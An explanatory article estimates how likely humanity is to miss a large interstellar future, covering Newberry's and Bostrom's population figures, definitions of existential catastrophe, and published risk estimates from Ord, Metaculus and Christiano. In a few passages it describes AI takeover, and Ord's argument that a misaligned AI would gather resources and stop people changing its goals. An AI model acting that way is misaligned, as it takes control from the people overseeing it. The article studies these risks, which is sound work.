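# How likely is humanity to miss a large cosmic future? The estimates and the reasoning behind them

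## What is the large cosmic future, and what would count as missing it?

A large cosmic future is one in which civilisation descended from Earth spreads to many star systems and lasts for millions of years or more. Humanity misses this future if it never happens, whatever the cause. A war or a disease may kill everyone, a ruined civilisation may never rebuild, travel between the stars may prove impossible, or people may prefer to stay where they are. The question attracts interest mostly because a civilisation with the energy of many stars could support far more people, for far longer, than Earth can. Philosophers, astronomers and forecasters disagree widely about how probable such a future is.

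The word "failure" here does not imply that expansion would be good. People can ask how likely expansion is whether they hope for it or dread it. In *All Possible Views About Humanity's Future Are Wild*, Karnofsky (2021) argues that humanity has a serious chance of filling the galaxy, but adds that nobody can be confident whether this would be good or bad, especially if it stopped other forms of life from ever emerging.

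### How large could it be?

Roughly 100 billion people have lived so far. *How many lives does the future hold?* (Newberry 2021), a technical report from the Global Priorities Institute in Oxford, estimates how many more might live if humanity filled Earth, the Solar System, the Milky Way, or all the galaxies that anything sent from Earth could reach despite the expansion of the universe. For each region, Newberry multiplied a duration by a number of lives per century.

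For Earth alone, Newberry took the United Nations projection of about 11 billion people in 2100 and assumed that the population would stay at that level and that humanity would last another million years, the low end of the usual lifespan of a mammal species. Eleven billion lives a century for 10,000 centuries comes to a little over 10¹⁴ (100 trillion), a thousand times the number of people who have lived so far. Newberry regards both inputs as cautious. Published estimates of how many people Earth can support range from two billion to trillions, and the biosphere may last another billion years.

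Energy limits how many people the Solar System can support. The Sun emits about two billion times as much power as reaches Earth, so Newberry scaled up the population by the same factor, to some 2 × 10¹⁹ people, most of them in artificial habitats in space. Newberry treated every duration between one million and five billion years as equally likely. The upper limit is when the Sun leaves the main phase of its life. The average duration is 2.5 billion years, which gives a total of about 10²⁷ lives.

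For the larger regions, Newberry multiplied again by the number of stars in the galaxy, and then by the number of galaxies within reach. The duration for these regions depends on when stars stop forming, about ten trillion years from now. Newberry averaged over that span, then halved the result in case the vacuum of space is unstable and will one day collapse.

| Region settled | Duration | Lives per century | Total lives |
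|---|---|---|---|
| Earth only | 1 million years | 10¹⁰ | at least 10¹⁴ |
| Solar System | 2.5 billion years | 2 × 10¹⁹ | 10²⁷ |
| Milky Way | 2.5 trillion years | 10²⁵ | 10³⁵ or 10³⁶ |
| All reachable galaxies | 2.5 or 50 trillion years | 10³⁵ | 10⁴⁵ or 10⁴⁶ |

The bottom two rows are less reliable than the top two. Both totals differ by a factor of ten between Newberry's text and summary table, and the text gives the duration for all reachable galaxies as 50 trillion years while describing it as the same as the Milky Way's 2.5 trillion. A larger error affects the number of lives per century in the galaxy. Newberry's stated method multiplies 2 × 10¹⁹ people by at least 10¹¹ stars, which gives at least 2 × 10³⁰, but Newberry reports 10²⁵. Following that method would raise both totals about a hundred-thousandfold. Newberry warns that other stars differ from the Sun but doesn't adjust for it.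 The figures for Earth and the Solar System don't depend on this step, and they already differ by a factor of ten trillion.

A better-known pair of figures comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who started from the number of stars within reach. In *Superintelligence* (2014), he imagined self-replicating probes, which are spacecraft that land, build an industrial base from local material and launch copies of themselves. Such probes could reach 10¹⁸ to 10²⁰ stars if they travelled at between 50 and 99 per cent of the speed of light, according to *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI* (Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn, 2020). If one star in ten has a planet that people could live on, if necessary after re-engineering its climate, and each such planet houses a billion people at a time for a billion years, with lives of a century, then the upper figure of 10²⁰ stars gives 10³⁵ lives (10¹⁹ planets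 × 10⁹ people × 10⁷ centuries).

A billion people per planet is fewer than Earth already holds, and Bostrom notes that artificial habitats would add many orders of magnitude. The estimate is generous in assuming that there are no other civilisations. If others have taken some of those stars, or will take them before we do, the total is smaller.

Bostrom's second figure is at least 10⁵⁸ lives. It also assumes that a computer can run a human mind, that a mind run this way is a person, and that a mature civilisation would surround its stars with solar collectors (Dyson spheres) to power the computers. *Superintelligence 8*, an online guide to that chapter of the book, gives the resulting computing budget as at least 10⁸⁵ operations, which is about 10²⁷ for each simulated century of life. Both figures assume the same number of stars, so the extra factor of 10²³ comes entirely from the premises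 about minds, computers and energy.

Counting lives also becomes odd when the lives are digital. One commenter on an online excerpt from Bostrom's book objected that digital beings might be copyable, practically immortal, or members of swarms in which the individual hardly matters, and that nobody knows how to weigh such a future against one full of people. Newberry assumes that the equivalent of a human life remains a meaningful unit. Either way, the totals are better evidence of how large the future could be than of how valuable it would be.

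### From what could happen to what is likely

Each of these counts describes what could happen, without estimating how likely it is. Newberry's 10²⁷ lives, for example, would exist only if people settled the Solar System to its full capacity. Estimating the likelihood requires a credence, which is a degree of belief stated as a probability. Karnofsky lists the ways in which humanity and its descendants might never spread through the galaxy and gives them a combined probability of more than 50 per cent, though he would feel "very weird" calling them overwhelmingly likely. Such a number is a judgement about evidence rather than a measured frequency, because nobody can rerun human history and count the successes.

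When possible outcomes differ this much in size, the median and the mean can be very different. Suppose a sceptic thinks humanity has a one-in-a-million chance of settling the Solar System and otherwise expects it to spend its remaining million years on Earth. The sceptic's median is about 10¹⁴ future lives, meaning that the true number is as likely to be higher as lower. The mean, or expected value, weights each outcome by its probability. A one-in-a-million chance of 10²⁷ lives adds 10²¹ to the mean, which makes it ten million times the median. Almost all of the mean comes from settlement, which the sceptic firmly expects not to happen.

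Newberry's main estimate of 10³⁰ future lives is a mean, so a reader can accept it and still think humanity will very probably never reach another star.

Newberry also considers an extremely conservative reader, who gives humanity no chance of settling the Milky Way or anything beyond it and a 1 in 10,000 chance of settling the Solar System. This reader expects a trillionth of future resources to go to digital people, who use them a billion times as efficiently as biological people do. Newberry reports a mean of 10²⁸ lives, which looks wrong. Multiplying the stated inputs gives roughly 10²³, and 10²⁸ is more than the Solar System would hold on those inputs even if its settlement were certain. The lesson still holds, since 10²³ is a billion times the Earth-only figure, but the size of the mean is no evidence that the future it describes is probable.

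The same distinction arises when researchers combine several people's answers. If five forecasters put the chance of a disaster at 0.1, 1, 1, 5 and 50 per cent, their median is 1 per cent, but their mean is above 11 per cent because of the one 50 per cent estimate. A summary that gives only one of these figures can make the panel seem more or less worried, depending on which it gives.

### Extinction, existential catastrophe and failure

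Three terms in this debate are easy to confuse. Extinction is the death of all humans with no successors. An existential catastrophe is an event that permanently destroys most of humanity's potential, and extinction is one kind. Failure to reach the large cosmic future is an outcome that can occur with or without a catastrophe.

The second term comes from Bostrom. In his 2013 article *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* he called a risk existential if it could end intelligent life from Earth before its time, or else permanently and drastically ruin its prospects of developing well. He sorted the possible catastrophes by their relation to technological maturity, which Bostrom and colleagues describe as productivity and control over nature close to the feasible maximum. There are four classes:

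- Human extinction, before maturity. An engineered pandemic that leaves no survivors is an example.
- Permanent stagnation, in which people survive but never reach maturity. A nuclear war might destroy industry, and the survivors might never rebuild it because earlier generations had used up the accessible fuel and ores.
- Flawed realisation, in which civilisation reaches maturity in a form that is bad and beyond repair. Karnofsky describes one way this could happen: whoever designed a society of digital minds could have its environment reset itself whenever a given ruler or religion began to lose its hold.
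- Subsequent ruination, in which a mature civilisation has good prospects and later loses them for good, for instance in a war between its settlements a thousand years on.

What counts as missing a large cosmic future depends partly on what one thinks a catastrophe destroys. The philosopher Toby Ord speaks of the destruction of humanity's "longterm potential", and *Are existential risks just about humanity* points out that he did not mean "humanity" to exclude other animals or whatever succeeds our species. Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, compares definitions based on lost potential with definitions based on lost expected value. She also distinguishes ex ante definitions, based on prospects when the event occurs, from ex post ones, based on how things turn out.

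The sceptic with the one-in-a-million credence shows why this matters. Suppose some event makes settlement of the Solar System impossible. If value scales with the number of lives, the event removes almost all of the future's expected value, but the future the sceptic thought nearly certain is unchanged. In the online discussion of *Existential Risk and Existential Hope*, a paper on these definitions, one commenter was unsure whether to call this a catastrophe. Another replied that Bostrom had in mind just this kind of case, where a small chance of settling the galaxy accounts for most of the expected value.

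The definitions also come apart over particular futures:

| Future | Extinction? | Existential catastrophe? | Failure to reach the large cosmic future? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A happy civilisation stays on Earth by choice | No | Disputed | Yes |
| AI systems replace humans and spread | No, if they count as successors | Depends on the value of what they build | No |
| A tyranny rules the galaxy for good | No | Yes, as flawed realisation | No |
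| Civilisation collapses and recovers | No | No, if its prospects recover too | No, if it later spreads |
| Humans die out and another intelligent species evolves on Earth | Yes | Yes, if only human potential counts; otherwise unclear | No, if the new species spreads |

A happy civilisation that never leaves Earth clearly misses the large cosmic future, but it is the hardest of these cases to classify as an existential catastrophe. The commenter who defended the expected-value definition would count a path with no further progress as one, even if it brought good lives for billions of people. On Newberry's figures, such a world would have 10¹⁴ lives and give up at least 10²⁷. But a civilisation that could leave and each century decides against it has destroyed nothing, because its descendants can still change their minds, and it would be strange to look for the date of the catastrophe. Its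 potential runs out only when leaving becomes impossible, and by then nobody may have done anything that looks like a disaster.

A large cosmic future could still happen if AI systems replaced humanity. Karnofsky observes that machines that destroyed humanity could develop their own technology and settle the galaxy, so the galaxy would stay empty only if humanity died out and left no intelligent machines behind. A forecaster may therefore be very worried about AI and still think a large future of some kind is likely. Survey questions about "human extinction" add to the confusion, because even respondents who regard the machines as humanity's heirs will usually count this scenario as extinction.

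Whether a collapse counts as missing the large future can depend on when it is judged. Suppose a war cuts humanity's chance of eventually spreading through space from 50 per cent to 20 per cent. Under an ex ante definition based on expected value, the war is an existential catastrophe on the day it ends. If the survivors' descendants settle the galaxy anyway, it was not an existential catastrophe under an ex post definition. Recovery through a new intelligent species is a more remote case of the same kind. Earth may stay habitable long enough for one to evolve, but there is no guarantee that one will, or that it would care about anything humans care about.

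### The chance as a product

Because the large cosmic future needs several things to go right, its probability breaks up into factors. Each factor after the first has to be a conditional probability, that is, the probability of one thing given that another has happened. Mathematicians write the probability of B given A as P(B | A). Then:

P(large future) = P(A) × P(B | A) × P(C | A and B)

A means that civilisation from Earth avoids a terminal catastrophe, after which nothing from Earth could ever spread. B means that it becomes able to settle other stars, and C means that it does so and the settlements last. The chance of failure is one minus the product of the three probabilities.

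Most of Karnofsky's reasons why humanity might never fill the galaxy fit under one of these factors. Self-destruction that leaves no successors falls under A, and an insurmountable obstacle to travel or construction in space falls under B. Several reasons fall under C: nobody may want to go, opponents may stop those who want to, settlements may not last for billions of years, or an alien civilisation may get there first or stand in the way. He also mentions that the world may be a simulation, which doesn't fit neatly under any factor. Bostrom and colleagues raise the same possibility and note that the apparent resources of the cosmos might then be an illusion.

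In an invented example, humanity has an 80 per cent chance of avoiding terminal catastrophe, a 70 per cent chance of becoming able to expand if it survives, and a 50 per cent chance of expanding and lasting if it survives and gains that ability. Multiplying these gives a 28 per cent chance of a large future and a 72 per cent chance of missing it. Catastrophe accounts for only 20 of those 72 percentage points. Halving the risk of catastrophe, from 20 per cent to 10, would raise the chance of a large future to only 31.5 per cent.

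The chance of success is a product of probabilities, so it can't exceed the smallest of them. Someone who is sure that humanity will survive, but gives interstellar settlement one chance in a hundred of being possible, must put the chance of failure at 99 per cent or more. Likewise, an estimate of catastrophe risk alone sets a minimum for the chance of failure, provided that the catastrophes rule out every successor and every recovery.

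The conditions inside the brackets matter because the same technology can affect more than one factor. Bostrom and colleagues expect that strongly superintelligent AI, meaning systems far beyond human ability in general, would make space settlement feasible within some years of its arrival. They also think it plausible that the risk of destruction from such systems is not very small. If they are right, the ability to expand should be more common among futures in which civilisation survives than among all futures. A forecaster who estimated B across all futures, including those in which everyone is already dead, and then multiplied by A would count the same deaths twice.

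If the future also has to be good, the formula needs one more factor:

P(large and good future) = P(large future) × P(good | large future)

With the numbers above and an even chance that a large future is a good one, the result is 14 per cent. A galaxy-wide tyranny passes the first three factors but fails this one. The happy civilisation that stays on Earth has already failed at C. Treating goodness as yes-or-no is a simplification, because a large future might achieve only a tenth or a thousandth of what it could have. A reader can allow for this by replacing the last factor with the share of the best attainable value that a large future would achieve on average. The product is then an expected value instead of a probability.

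## What numbers have been published, and what does each one measure?

Most published estimates cover only the first of those three factors, the chance of avoiding a terminal catastrophe, and most stop at about the year 2100. They also measure different outcomes. Some forecasters estimated the chance that every human dies and others the chance of existential catastrophe, while the astronomer Martin Rees estimated the chance that present civilisation ends.

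*Database of existential risk estimates* (Aird, 2020) gathers these numbers in a public spreadsheet. Aird, then a researcher at Convergence Analysis, took many of them from a literature review first published in 2020 and reissued as a book chapter, *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood* (Beard, Rowe and Fox, 2024). The review covers 67 quantified claims about 13 kinds of hazard. Aird added estimates from less formal sources, such as podcasts and online articles.

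Except for the 2008 survey and the latest Metaculus figure, the entries below follow Aird's spreadsheet.

| Estimator | Outcome | Period | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| John Leslie, 1996 | Human extinction | Next five centuries | At least 30% |
| Nick Bostrom, 2002 | "Existential disaster will do us in" | No date | Probably at least 25% |
| Martin Rees, 2003 | Present civilisation on Earth does not survive | To 2100 | At least 50% |
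| Oxford conference survey, 2008 | Human extinction | To 2100 | 19% (median) |
| Ben Todd or 80,000 Hours, 2017 | Human extinction | Next century | Probably at least 3% |
| Metaculus, July 2019 | No living humans on Earth | On 1 January 2100 | 1% (median), 8% (mean) |
| William MacAskill, 2019–20 | Existential catastrophe | 21st century | 1% |
| Toby Ord, 2020 | Existential catastrophe | To 2120 | About 1 in 6 |
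| Metaculus, November 2025 | Human extinction | To 2100 | 1% |

Rees's estimate is the highest and concerns the mildest outcome, the end of present civilisation. A later civilisation could still rebuild and settle other stars, so a 50% chance that ours ends this century is compatible with a much better than 50% chance of a large cosmic future.

Bostrom's number has no end date, so it doesn't conflict with MacAskill's. The risk could be 1 per cent this century and 25 per cent or more over all time. MacAskill and Ord do disagree, because both estimate the risk of existential catastrophe over roughly the same period and Ord's figure is about 17 times MacAskill's.

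The philosopher Leslie called the chance of avoiding extinction for five centuries "encouragingly high, perhaps as high as 70 percent", which Aird restates as a risk of at least 30 per cent. If the risk is the same in each century, 30 per cent over five centuries is about 7 per cent a century. An archived Wikipedia article, *Global catastrophic risk*, gives about 9 per cent a century, which is too high because it would leave only a 62 per cent chance of surviving all five.

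### The 2008 conference survey

Aird guessed in 2020 that most of his readers had met at least one estimate from a single informal survey, and he believed it had played a part in his own change of career. Sandberg and Bostrom (2008), in *Global Catastrophic Risks Survey*, reported the results. They had circulated a questionnaire at a conference on global catastrophic risk in Oxford in July 2008. Participants gave their best guess at the chance that each of several hazards would kill at least a million people, at least a billion people, or everyone before 2100. These were the median answers:

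| Hazard | At least 1 million dead | At least 1 billion dead | Extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Molecular nanotechnology weapons | 25% | 10% | 5% |
| Superintelligent AI | 10% | 5% | 5% |
| All wars, including civil wars | 98% | 30% | 4% |
| Biggest engineered pandemic | 30% | 10% | 2% |
| All nuclear wars | 30% | 10% | 1% |
| Biggest nanotechnology accident | 5% | 1% | 0.5% |
| Biggest natural pandemic | 60% | 5% | 0.05% |
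| All acts of nuclear terrorism | 15% | 1% | 0.03% |
| Any cause | – | – | 19% |

Molecular nanotechnology means machinery that builds objects molecule by molecule, and in 2008 it ranked alongside AI at the top of the list.

The hazards that kill the most people are often not the most likely to cause extinction. Participants thought a natural pandemic was twice as likely as an engineered one to kill a million people, but only one-fortieth as likely to cause extinction. For AI, the median probabilities of a billion deaths and of extinction are the same, as would be expected if any AI disaster that large left no survivors.

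The eight extinction medians add up to 17.6 per cent, close to the 19 per cent that participants gave for extinction from any cause. This is weaker evidence of consistency than it looks, because medians of separate answers need not add up to the overall figure, and the figure for all wars already includes nuclear wars. Several participants also named hazards not on the list, including climate-induced disasters, asteroid impacts and totalitarian world government.

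Sandberg and Bostrom asked readers to take the results "with a grain of salt". They left out blank answers, but some participants may have meant a blank as zero, and counting those as zeros would have lowered the medians. They didn't report how many people took part. *Database of existential risk estimates* cites the appendix of the review by Beard and colleagues, which puts the number at 13. If all 13 answered, the median of 19 per cent is the seventh-highest answer, and replacing two or three participants could have changed it. People who choose to attend a four-day conference on global catastrophe are also probably more worried than most.

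### Metaculus on extinction

Metaculus, a website that pools volunteers' forecasts, draws on a much larger group. By November 2025, about 1,700 people had answered the question *Will humans go extinct before 2100?* (jzima, 2017), and the pooled forecast was 1 per cent. Arepo, Grilo and colleagues (2024) recorded a forecast of 2 per cent in March 2024, and an undated forum post, *Is it so much to ask for a nice reliable aggregated x-risk*, gives 0.3 per cent.

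The 2019 mean of 8 per cent is well above the median of 1 per cent because a minority gave far higher numbers than the rest. A smaller Metaculus question, *Five years after AGI, will humans be extinct?*, has the same pattern. AGI is artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do most of what people can. Among the 70 people who answered, the median forecast was 1.0 per cent and the mean 13.2 per cent. Anyone who cites "the Metaculus estimate" has to choose between the median and the mean. The May 2020 copy of Aird's spreadsheet uses the 2019 median of 1 per cent in its calculations, while *xrisk questions*, a later export of the same database, enters the 2019 forecast as 8 per cent.

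The site's forecasts on related questions are also hard to reconcile. When the extinction forecast was 0.3 per cent, another set of Metaculus questions implied a 12 per cent chance that the population would fall by more than 95 per cent by 2100. Both could be true if nearly all such collapses left survivors who recovered. A 95 per cent fall from today's population would leave about 400 million people. In late 2025, Metaculus forecasters gave a 22 per cent chance of extinction within 20 years of the population falling below that number. Multiplying 12 per cent by 22 per cent gives 2.7 per cent, about nine times the direct forecast. Different people answered the questions at different times, which may explain part of the gap. A second Metaculus figure for the collapse, 3.7 per cent, lowers the product to 0.8 per cent. Forecasters also have little reason to take the question of human extinction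 seriously, because nobody can collect points for correctly predicting it.

Even a perfect forecast of this question would leave much uncertainty about whether humanity will miss a large cosmic future. Its 2019 wording was whether there would be "zero living humans on planet earth" at the start of 2100, so the literal answer would be yes if everyone had moved to Mars. Another intelligent civilization might also evolve on Earth after human extinction. Metaculus' *If humanity goes extinct, will another intelligent civilization evolve while Earth remains* (2022) had a pooled forecast of 40 per cent from 93 people.

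Most humans could also die without humanity losing its future. In the forecasts that Arepo and colleagues collected, a population that fell below 400 million this century had a 69 per cent chance of climbing back above a billion by the year 3000.

### Numbers for the whole question

Very few people have published a number for anything close to the whole question. Karnofsky puts the chance that humanity never fills the galaxy at "more than 50 per cent". Ord's estimate is probably the best known. Besides his 1 in 6 chance of catastrophe by 2120, he gives humanity roughly a 1 in 2 chance of avoiding every existential catastrophe and eventually "achieving something close to the best future open to us", as Aird records it.

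Catastrophe by 2120, which Ord puts at 1 in 6, accounts for about 17 points of his 50 per cent chance that humanity falls short. The other 33 points must come from later catastrophes or from futures that disappoint without one. That is about twice the risk he assigns to catastrophe by 2120, although the 1 in 6 gets nearly all the attention. Ord's numbers also imply a 60 per cent chance of success if humanity gets through the next century intact (0.5 divided by 5/6).

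Ord also requires a successful future to be good, which a large cosmic future need not be. Someone who shared his credences could therefore put the chance of a large future above one half. The possibility that humanity fulfils its potential without expanding into space should affect the estimate less, because Ord counts distant galaxies as part of that potential in his 2020 book, *The Precipice*.

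The astrophysicist J. Richard Gott was far more pessimistic. In 1993, reasoning only from humanity's place in its own history, he gave a 5 per cent probability that humanity would either end within 5,100 years or last more than 7.8 million. The chance of the second outcome is therefore at most 5 per cent, a tenth of Ord's chance of success. Gott's figure doesn't directly measure how far humanity spreads, only how long it lasts, but a civilisation that settled many stars would presumably hope to last longer than 7.8 million years.

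The export of Aird's database also includes an estimate from a commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum, who thought it "fairly likely (>20%)" that sentient life would survive for at least billions of years. Animals are sentient, so an Earth with fish and no civilisation could meet this condition for as long as the planet stayed habitable.

There are even fewer estimates of how much of the future's possible value humanity will realise. When a reader asked Aird what fraction of reachable resources would go to the best uses, he replied that he hadn't seen many such estimates and couldn't remember any framed in quite that way. Recent forecasts don't estimate this either. For example, the Metaculus figure from November 2025 covers only extinction.

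### Several numbers from one person

Differences in wording can matter as much as differences of opinion. In 2023 Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher formerly at OpenAI, published several estimates of the probability of a really bad outcome from AI, each defining that outcome differently. He put the chance of an AI takeover at 22 per cent, the chance that most humans would die within ten years of powerful AI at 20 per cent, and the chance that humanity would irreversibly damage its future within the same ten years at 46 per cent. By powerful AI he meant AI that makes human labour obsolete.

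These figures overlap. His breakdown allows a rough reconstruction:

| What happens | Counts towards takeover | Counts towards most humans dying | Counts towards a damaged future |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI takes over and most humans die within ten years | 11% | 11% | 11% |
| AI takes over and most humans live through those ten years | 11% | – | 11% |
| Most humans die for other reasons, such as a more destructive war | – | 9% | 9% |
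| Humanity damages its future in some other way | – | – | 15% |
| Total | 22% | 20% | 46% |

The last 15 points cover possibilities such as a permanent dystopia, unwise commitments that nobody can undo, and people "driving ourselves crazy" during very rapid technological change. None of the three totals is a probability of extinction. Christiano used "most humans" to mean more than half, and he stressed that a takeover need not kill anyone.

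The 46 per cent isn't a minimum for the chance of missing a large cosmic future either, because a damaged future can still be a large one. Mass death without a takeover, which accounts for 9 of the 46 points, is the outcome most likely to prevent anything from Earth from ever spreading, though that depends on whether the survivors could recover.

Al-Sibai's article, *Ex-OpenAI Safety Researcher Says There's a 20% Chance of AI Apocalypse*, reported that Christiano had said on a podcast that the chance of an AI takeover that kills a large share of humanity was 10 to 20 per cent. The headline used only the top of that range. The closest figure in his written list is 11 per cent.

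The numbers also depend on assumptions about what people will do. Christiano's figures allow for the efforts he expects people to make. He put the chance of a takeover by systems that humans build at 15 per cent, but thought it would be about 50 per cent with no effort to avoid it. Ord's estimate of 1 in 6 likewise assumes that humanity will respond to the dangers, and his estimate for business as usual is about 1 in 3.

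Christiano asked readers to treat his 2023 percentages as having half a significant figure, and said he might answer 50 per cent one day, 66 the next and 33 the day after. Only the 15 per cent had much to do with his work, and he didn't recommend deferring even to that. An earlier estimate of his was that failures to align AI (to make its aims match what people intend) reduce the future's expected value by 10 per cent. In 2019 he described that figure as "kind of a random number". Later commenters still use the 2023 list to compare his views with other people's.

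### Why the estimates are hard to combine

Aird last updated the live database in May 2023. He warns that the entries are unlikely to be very independent, because many of the estimators had seen each other's numbers or talked to each other at length. He adds that most entries within a category don't measure exactly the same thing, and it is often hard to tell what an estimator had in mind.

The forum post *Current Estimates for Likelihood of X-Risk?* puts the risk at about 10 per cent, with a range of 5 to 19 per cent, by 2100 or within a century. It cites four sources, but they are not all independent. One is the 2008 survey, and another is the Stern Review, a British government report on the economics of climate change that used an extinction risk of 0.1 per cent a year, or about 9.5 per cent a century. The other two are a magazine article that cites the survey and a report that cites both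 the survey and Stern. Stern's figure was a modelling assumption for weighing future costs and benefits, and Aird leaves it out of his database because nobody meant it as an estimate.

The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge, where the original review began, advises against repeating such estimates as facts or combining them without first checking how they interact. An average in the May 2020 copy of Aird's spreadsheet shows what can go wrong. Someone converted eight of the estimates of total risk to a common span of a century and averaged them, which gave a mean of 18.2 per cent and a median of 17.6. These figures are close to Ord's 1 in 6, but they aren't independent support for it, because his estimate is one of the eight. The 2008 survey is also included, as is Rees's even chance that present civilisation will end, which was averaged in as if it were a chance of extinction.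 Removing Rees's estimate alone lowers the mean to 13.5 per cent.

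## How is the risk of catastrophe in this century estimated?

Researchers have the most data on natural dangers, such as asteroids, volcanic eruptions and disease, because humans have always lived with them. In *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019) used how long humanity has already lasted to set an upper limit on the extinction risk from all natural causes together. This limit covers dangers that nobody has discovered yet, which would be left out if researchers estimated the risk from each known danger and added up the results.

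### Humanity's track record

Suppose humanity has the same small chance, μ, of dying out from natural causes each year (a constant hazard rate). Its chance of lasting t years is then e^(−μt). Anatomically modern humans have existed for at least 200,000 years. The chance of lasting that long would be only 10 per cent if the annual risk were 1 in 87,000, and about one in a million if it were 1 in 14,000. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues conclude that natural risk is likely to be below 1 in 87,000 a year, or about 0.1 per cent a century, and is almost certainly below 1 in 14,000 a year.

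The 10 per cent and the one in a million measure how well each level of risk fits the record. They aren't the probability that the true risk is that high, which also depends on what one believed before looking at the record.

A longer record gives a tighter limit. The table converts the paper's annual rates into risks per century:

| Start of the record | Years survived | Natural risk is likely below | Natural risk is almost certainly below |
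|---|---|---|---|
| Modern human fossils in Ethiopia | 200,000 | 0.12% a century | 0.69% a century |
| Older fossils in Morocco | 315,000 | 0.07% | 0.44% |
| Split from the Neanderthals | 588,000 | 0.04% | 0.24% |
| Origin of the genus *Homo* | 2 million | 0.01% | 0.07% |

The last row uses a looser definition of survival. Several species of *Homo* died out during those two million years, so the record shows that the genus survived, and a genus is more likely to survive than any one of its species. The calculation doesn't require the risk to have been constant, because the limit applies to its average.

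A long record of survival could still mislead, because only species that survive can look back on one. If a species needs 200,000 years to develop science, every scientist will belong to a species at least that old, no matter how dangerous their planet is. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues tested for this bias by adding a step to their model in which early humans become able to study their own past. They tried four assumptions about when this step happens.

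If the step to developing science happens by chance, at a constant rate, the bias is small. In a very dangerous world, few species develop science before they die out, and most of those that do develop it unusually fast, so their records are short. Suppose a species typically lasts 1,000 years and the step takes a million years on average. The typical scientist would then belong to a species about 1,000 years old. Humanity's much longer record is therefore evidence against such a dangerous world. However slow the step is, this version of the model weakens the limit only from 1 in 87,000 to about 1 in 53,000.

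The method fails if science always takes a fixed time nearly as long as humanity has existed. Every species that developed science would then have a long record of survival, so the record would be almost no evidence about the risk. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues find this implausible. With an extinction risk of 1 in 10,000 a year, the chance of surviving for 200,000 years is about 1 in 500 million (the paper gives 1 in 200 million). Anyone who thinks humanity may have been that lucky should also allow some chance that it could have developed science much sooner. If that chance is much larger than 1 in 500 million, most scientists in such a dangerous world would still belong to young species. Symbolic art and advanced tools became widespread in Europe and western Asia about 45,000 years ago, but they appeared in parts of Africa as early as 164,000 years ago. Art is a long way from science,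 but even a tiny chance of an early start is enough for the argument.

Other species provide a check that is less prone to this bias, because whether a mammal went extinct millions of years ago has little to do with whether humans are here to observe it. The highest fossil-based extinction rate for mammals that Snyder-Beattie and colleagues cite is about 1 in 560,000 per species per year. Hominin species (humans and their extinct relatives) lasted a median of about 620,000 years, or 970,000 after correcting for gaps in the fossil record. These figures are consistent with the limits.

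The frequency of large natural disasters mostly fits too. Asteroids at least five kilometres across strike about once every six million years, and the vast lava flows that accompanied some mass extinctions occur every 20 to 30 million years. The exception is very large volcanic eruptions, which may happen as often as once every 17,000 years. But humanity has survived some of these, including the largest of the past two million years, at Toba in Indonesia 74,000 years ago. Communities in South Africa thrived before and after it.

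Astronomers can also estimate the risk from asteroids by looking for the objects themselves. They have tracked 95 per cent of asteroids more than a kilometre across, and Ord puts the chance that one of that size will hit Earth in the coming century at 1 in 120,000 (ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins, 2025, *Extinction of the human species*). Most such impacts would probably leave survivors.

This method puts no upper limit on the risk from nuclear weapons or engineered diseases, because our ancestors never faced them. It covers only dangers that have stayed the same or shrunk, which excludes natural dangers that modern life has made worse. A new disease can now spread by plane, and a government could mistake a small asteroid for a nuclear attack and retaliate. ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins cite the risk researcher Seth Baum, who similarly argues that the limit ignores how natural threats might interact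 with the fragile systems of modern civilisation. Given humanity's survival record, modern conditions would need to have multiplied the risk of extinction from natural disease by at least 14 for it to reach 1 in 1,000 each year.

Human-made extinction risk can exceed the limit on natural risk even under modest assumptions. President Kennedy put the chance of nuclear war during the 1962 Cuban missile crisis at between one in three and even. If only one nuclear war in a thousand would end in extinction, the lower of Kennedy's odds gives a risk of 1 in 3,000 for that year, more than four times the natural limit of 1 in 14,000.

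### How Ord divides up the risk

There is no comparable record for human-made dangers, so estimates of them depend much more on judgement. Besides his total of 1 in 6 for existential catastrophe by 2120, Ord gave separate estimates for particular dangers. He repeated the four best-known figures in a talk in February 2024, published as *The Precipice Revisited*. Aird (2020), in *Some thoughts on Toby Ord’s existential risk estimates*, discusses the others:

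| Source of existential catastrophe | Ord's estimate for the century to 2120 |
|---|---|
| Unaligned AI | 1 in 10 |
| Engineered pandemics | 1 in 30 |
| Unforeseen human-made dangers | 1 in 30 |
| Other human-made dangers | 1 in 50 |
| Nuclear war | 1 in 1,000 |
| Climate change | 1 in 1,000 |
| Other environmental damage | 1 in 1,000 |
| Naturally arising pandemics | 1 in 10,000 |

If the dangers are independent, the chance that at least one of them causes a catastrophe is 17.8 per cent, slightly more than 1 in 6. AI accounts for more than half of it. Nuclear war and climate change together add about a fifth of a percentage point.

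Ord's estimate for AI starts from the claim that humans control the planet because of their mental abilities, including the ability to cooperate. A machine that surpassed people in almost every domain could take that control from them. Ord also argues that nobody knows how to give such a machine human values. When he wrote the book, a leading approach to general AI was reinforcement learning, which trains a system to maximise a numerical reward. A system with the wrong reward would have reason to gather resources and to stop people from changing its goals.

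Ord also cited a survey in which AI researchers gave an even chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2061. If so, the chance of such machines by 2120, when Ord's century ends, is at least one half, and his 1 in 10 implies at most a 1 in 5 chance of catastrophe once they exist. But the survey's results depended heavily on its wording. Researchers asked about occupations instead of tasks gave an even chance by 2138. On their answer, the chance of such machines by 2120 is below one half, so Ord's 1 in 10 would imply a risk above 1 in 5 if they arrive by then.

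Aird found it unclear which AI disasters the 1 in 10 includes. Ord mostly discusses a system that seizes control against its makers' wishes. He also mentions people gradually handing over power to machines, and people deliberately misusing AI that does exactly as they ask. If the 1 in 10 leaves out the last two, Ord's estimate for AI as a whole should be higher, and no other row of the table clearly includes them.

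About five percentage points of Ord's estimate come from the rows for unforeseen and other human-made dangers. The "other" row combines permanent dystopia, nanotechnology, microbes brought back from other planets, aliens and radical scientific experiments. The two rows cover the dangers with the least evidence, yet Ord rates the risk from each as at least 20 times that of nuclear war. This surprised Aird, as did Ord's view that environmental damage, such as overpopulation and the loss of species, is as dangerous as nuclear war.

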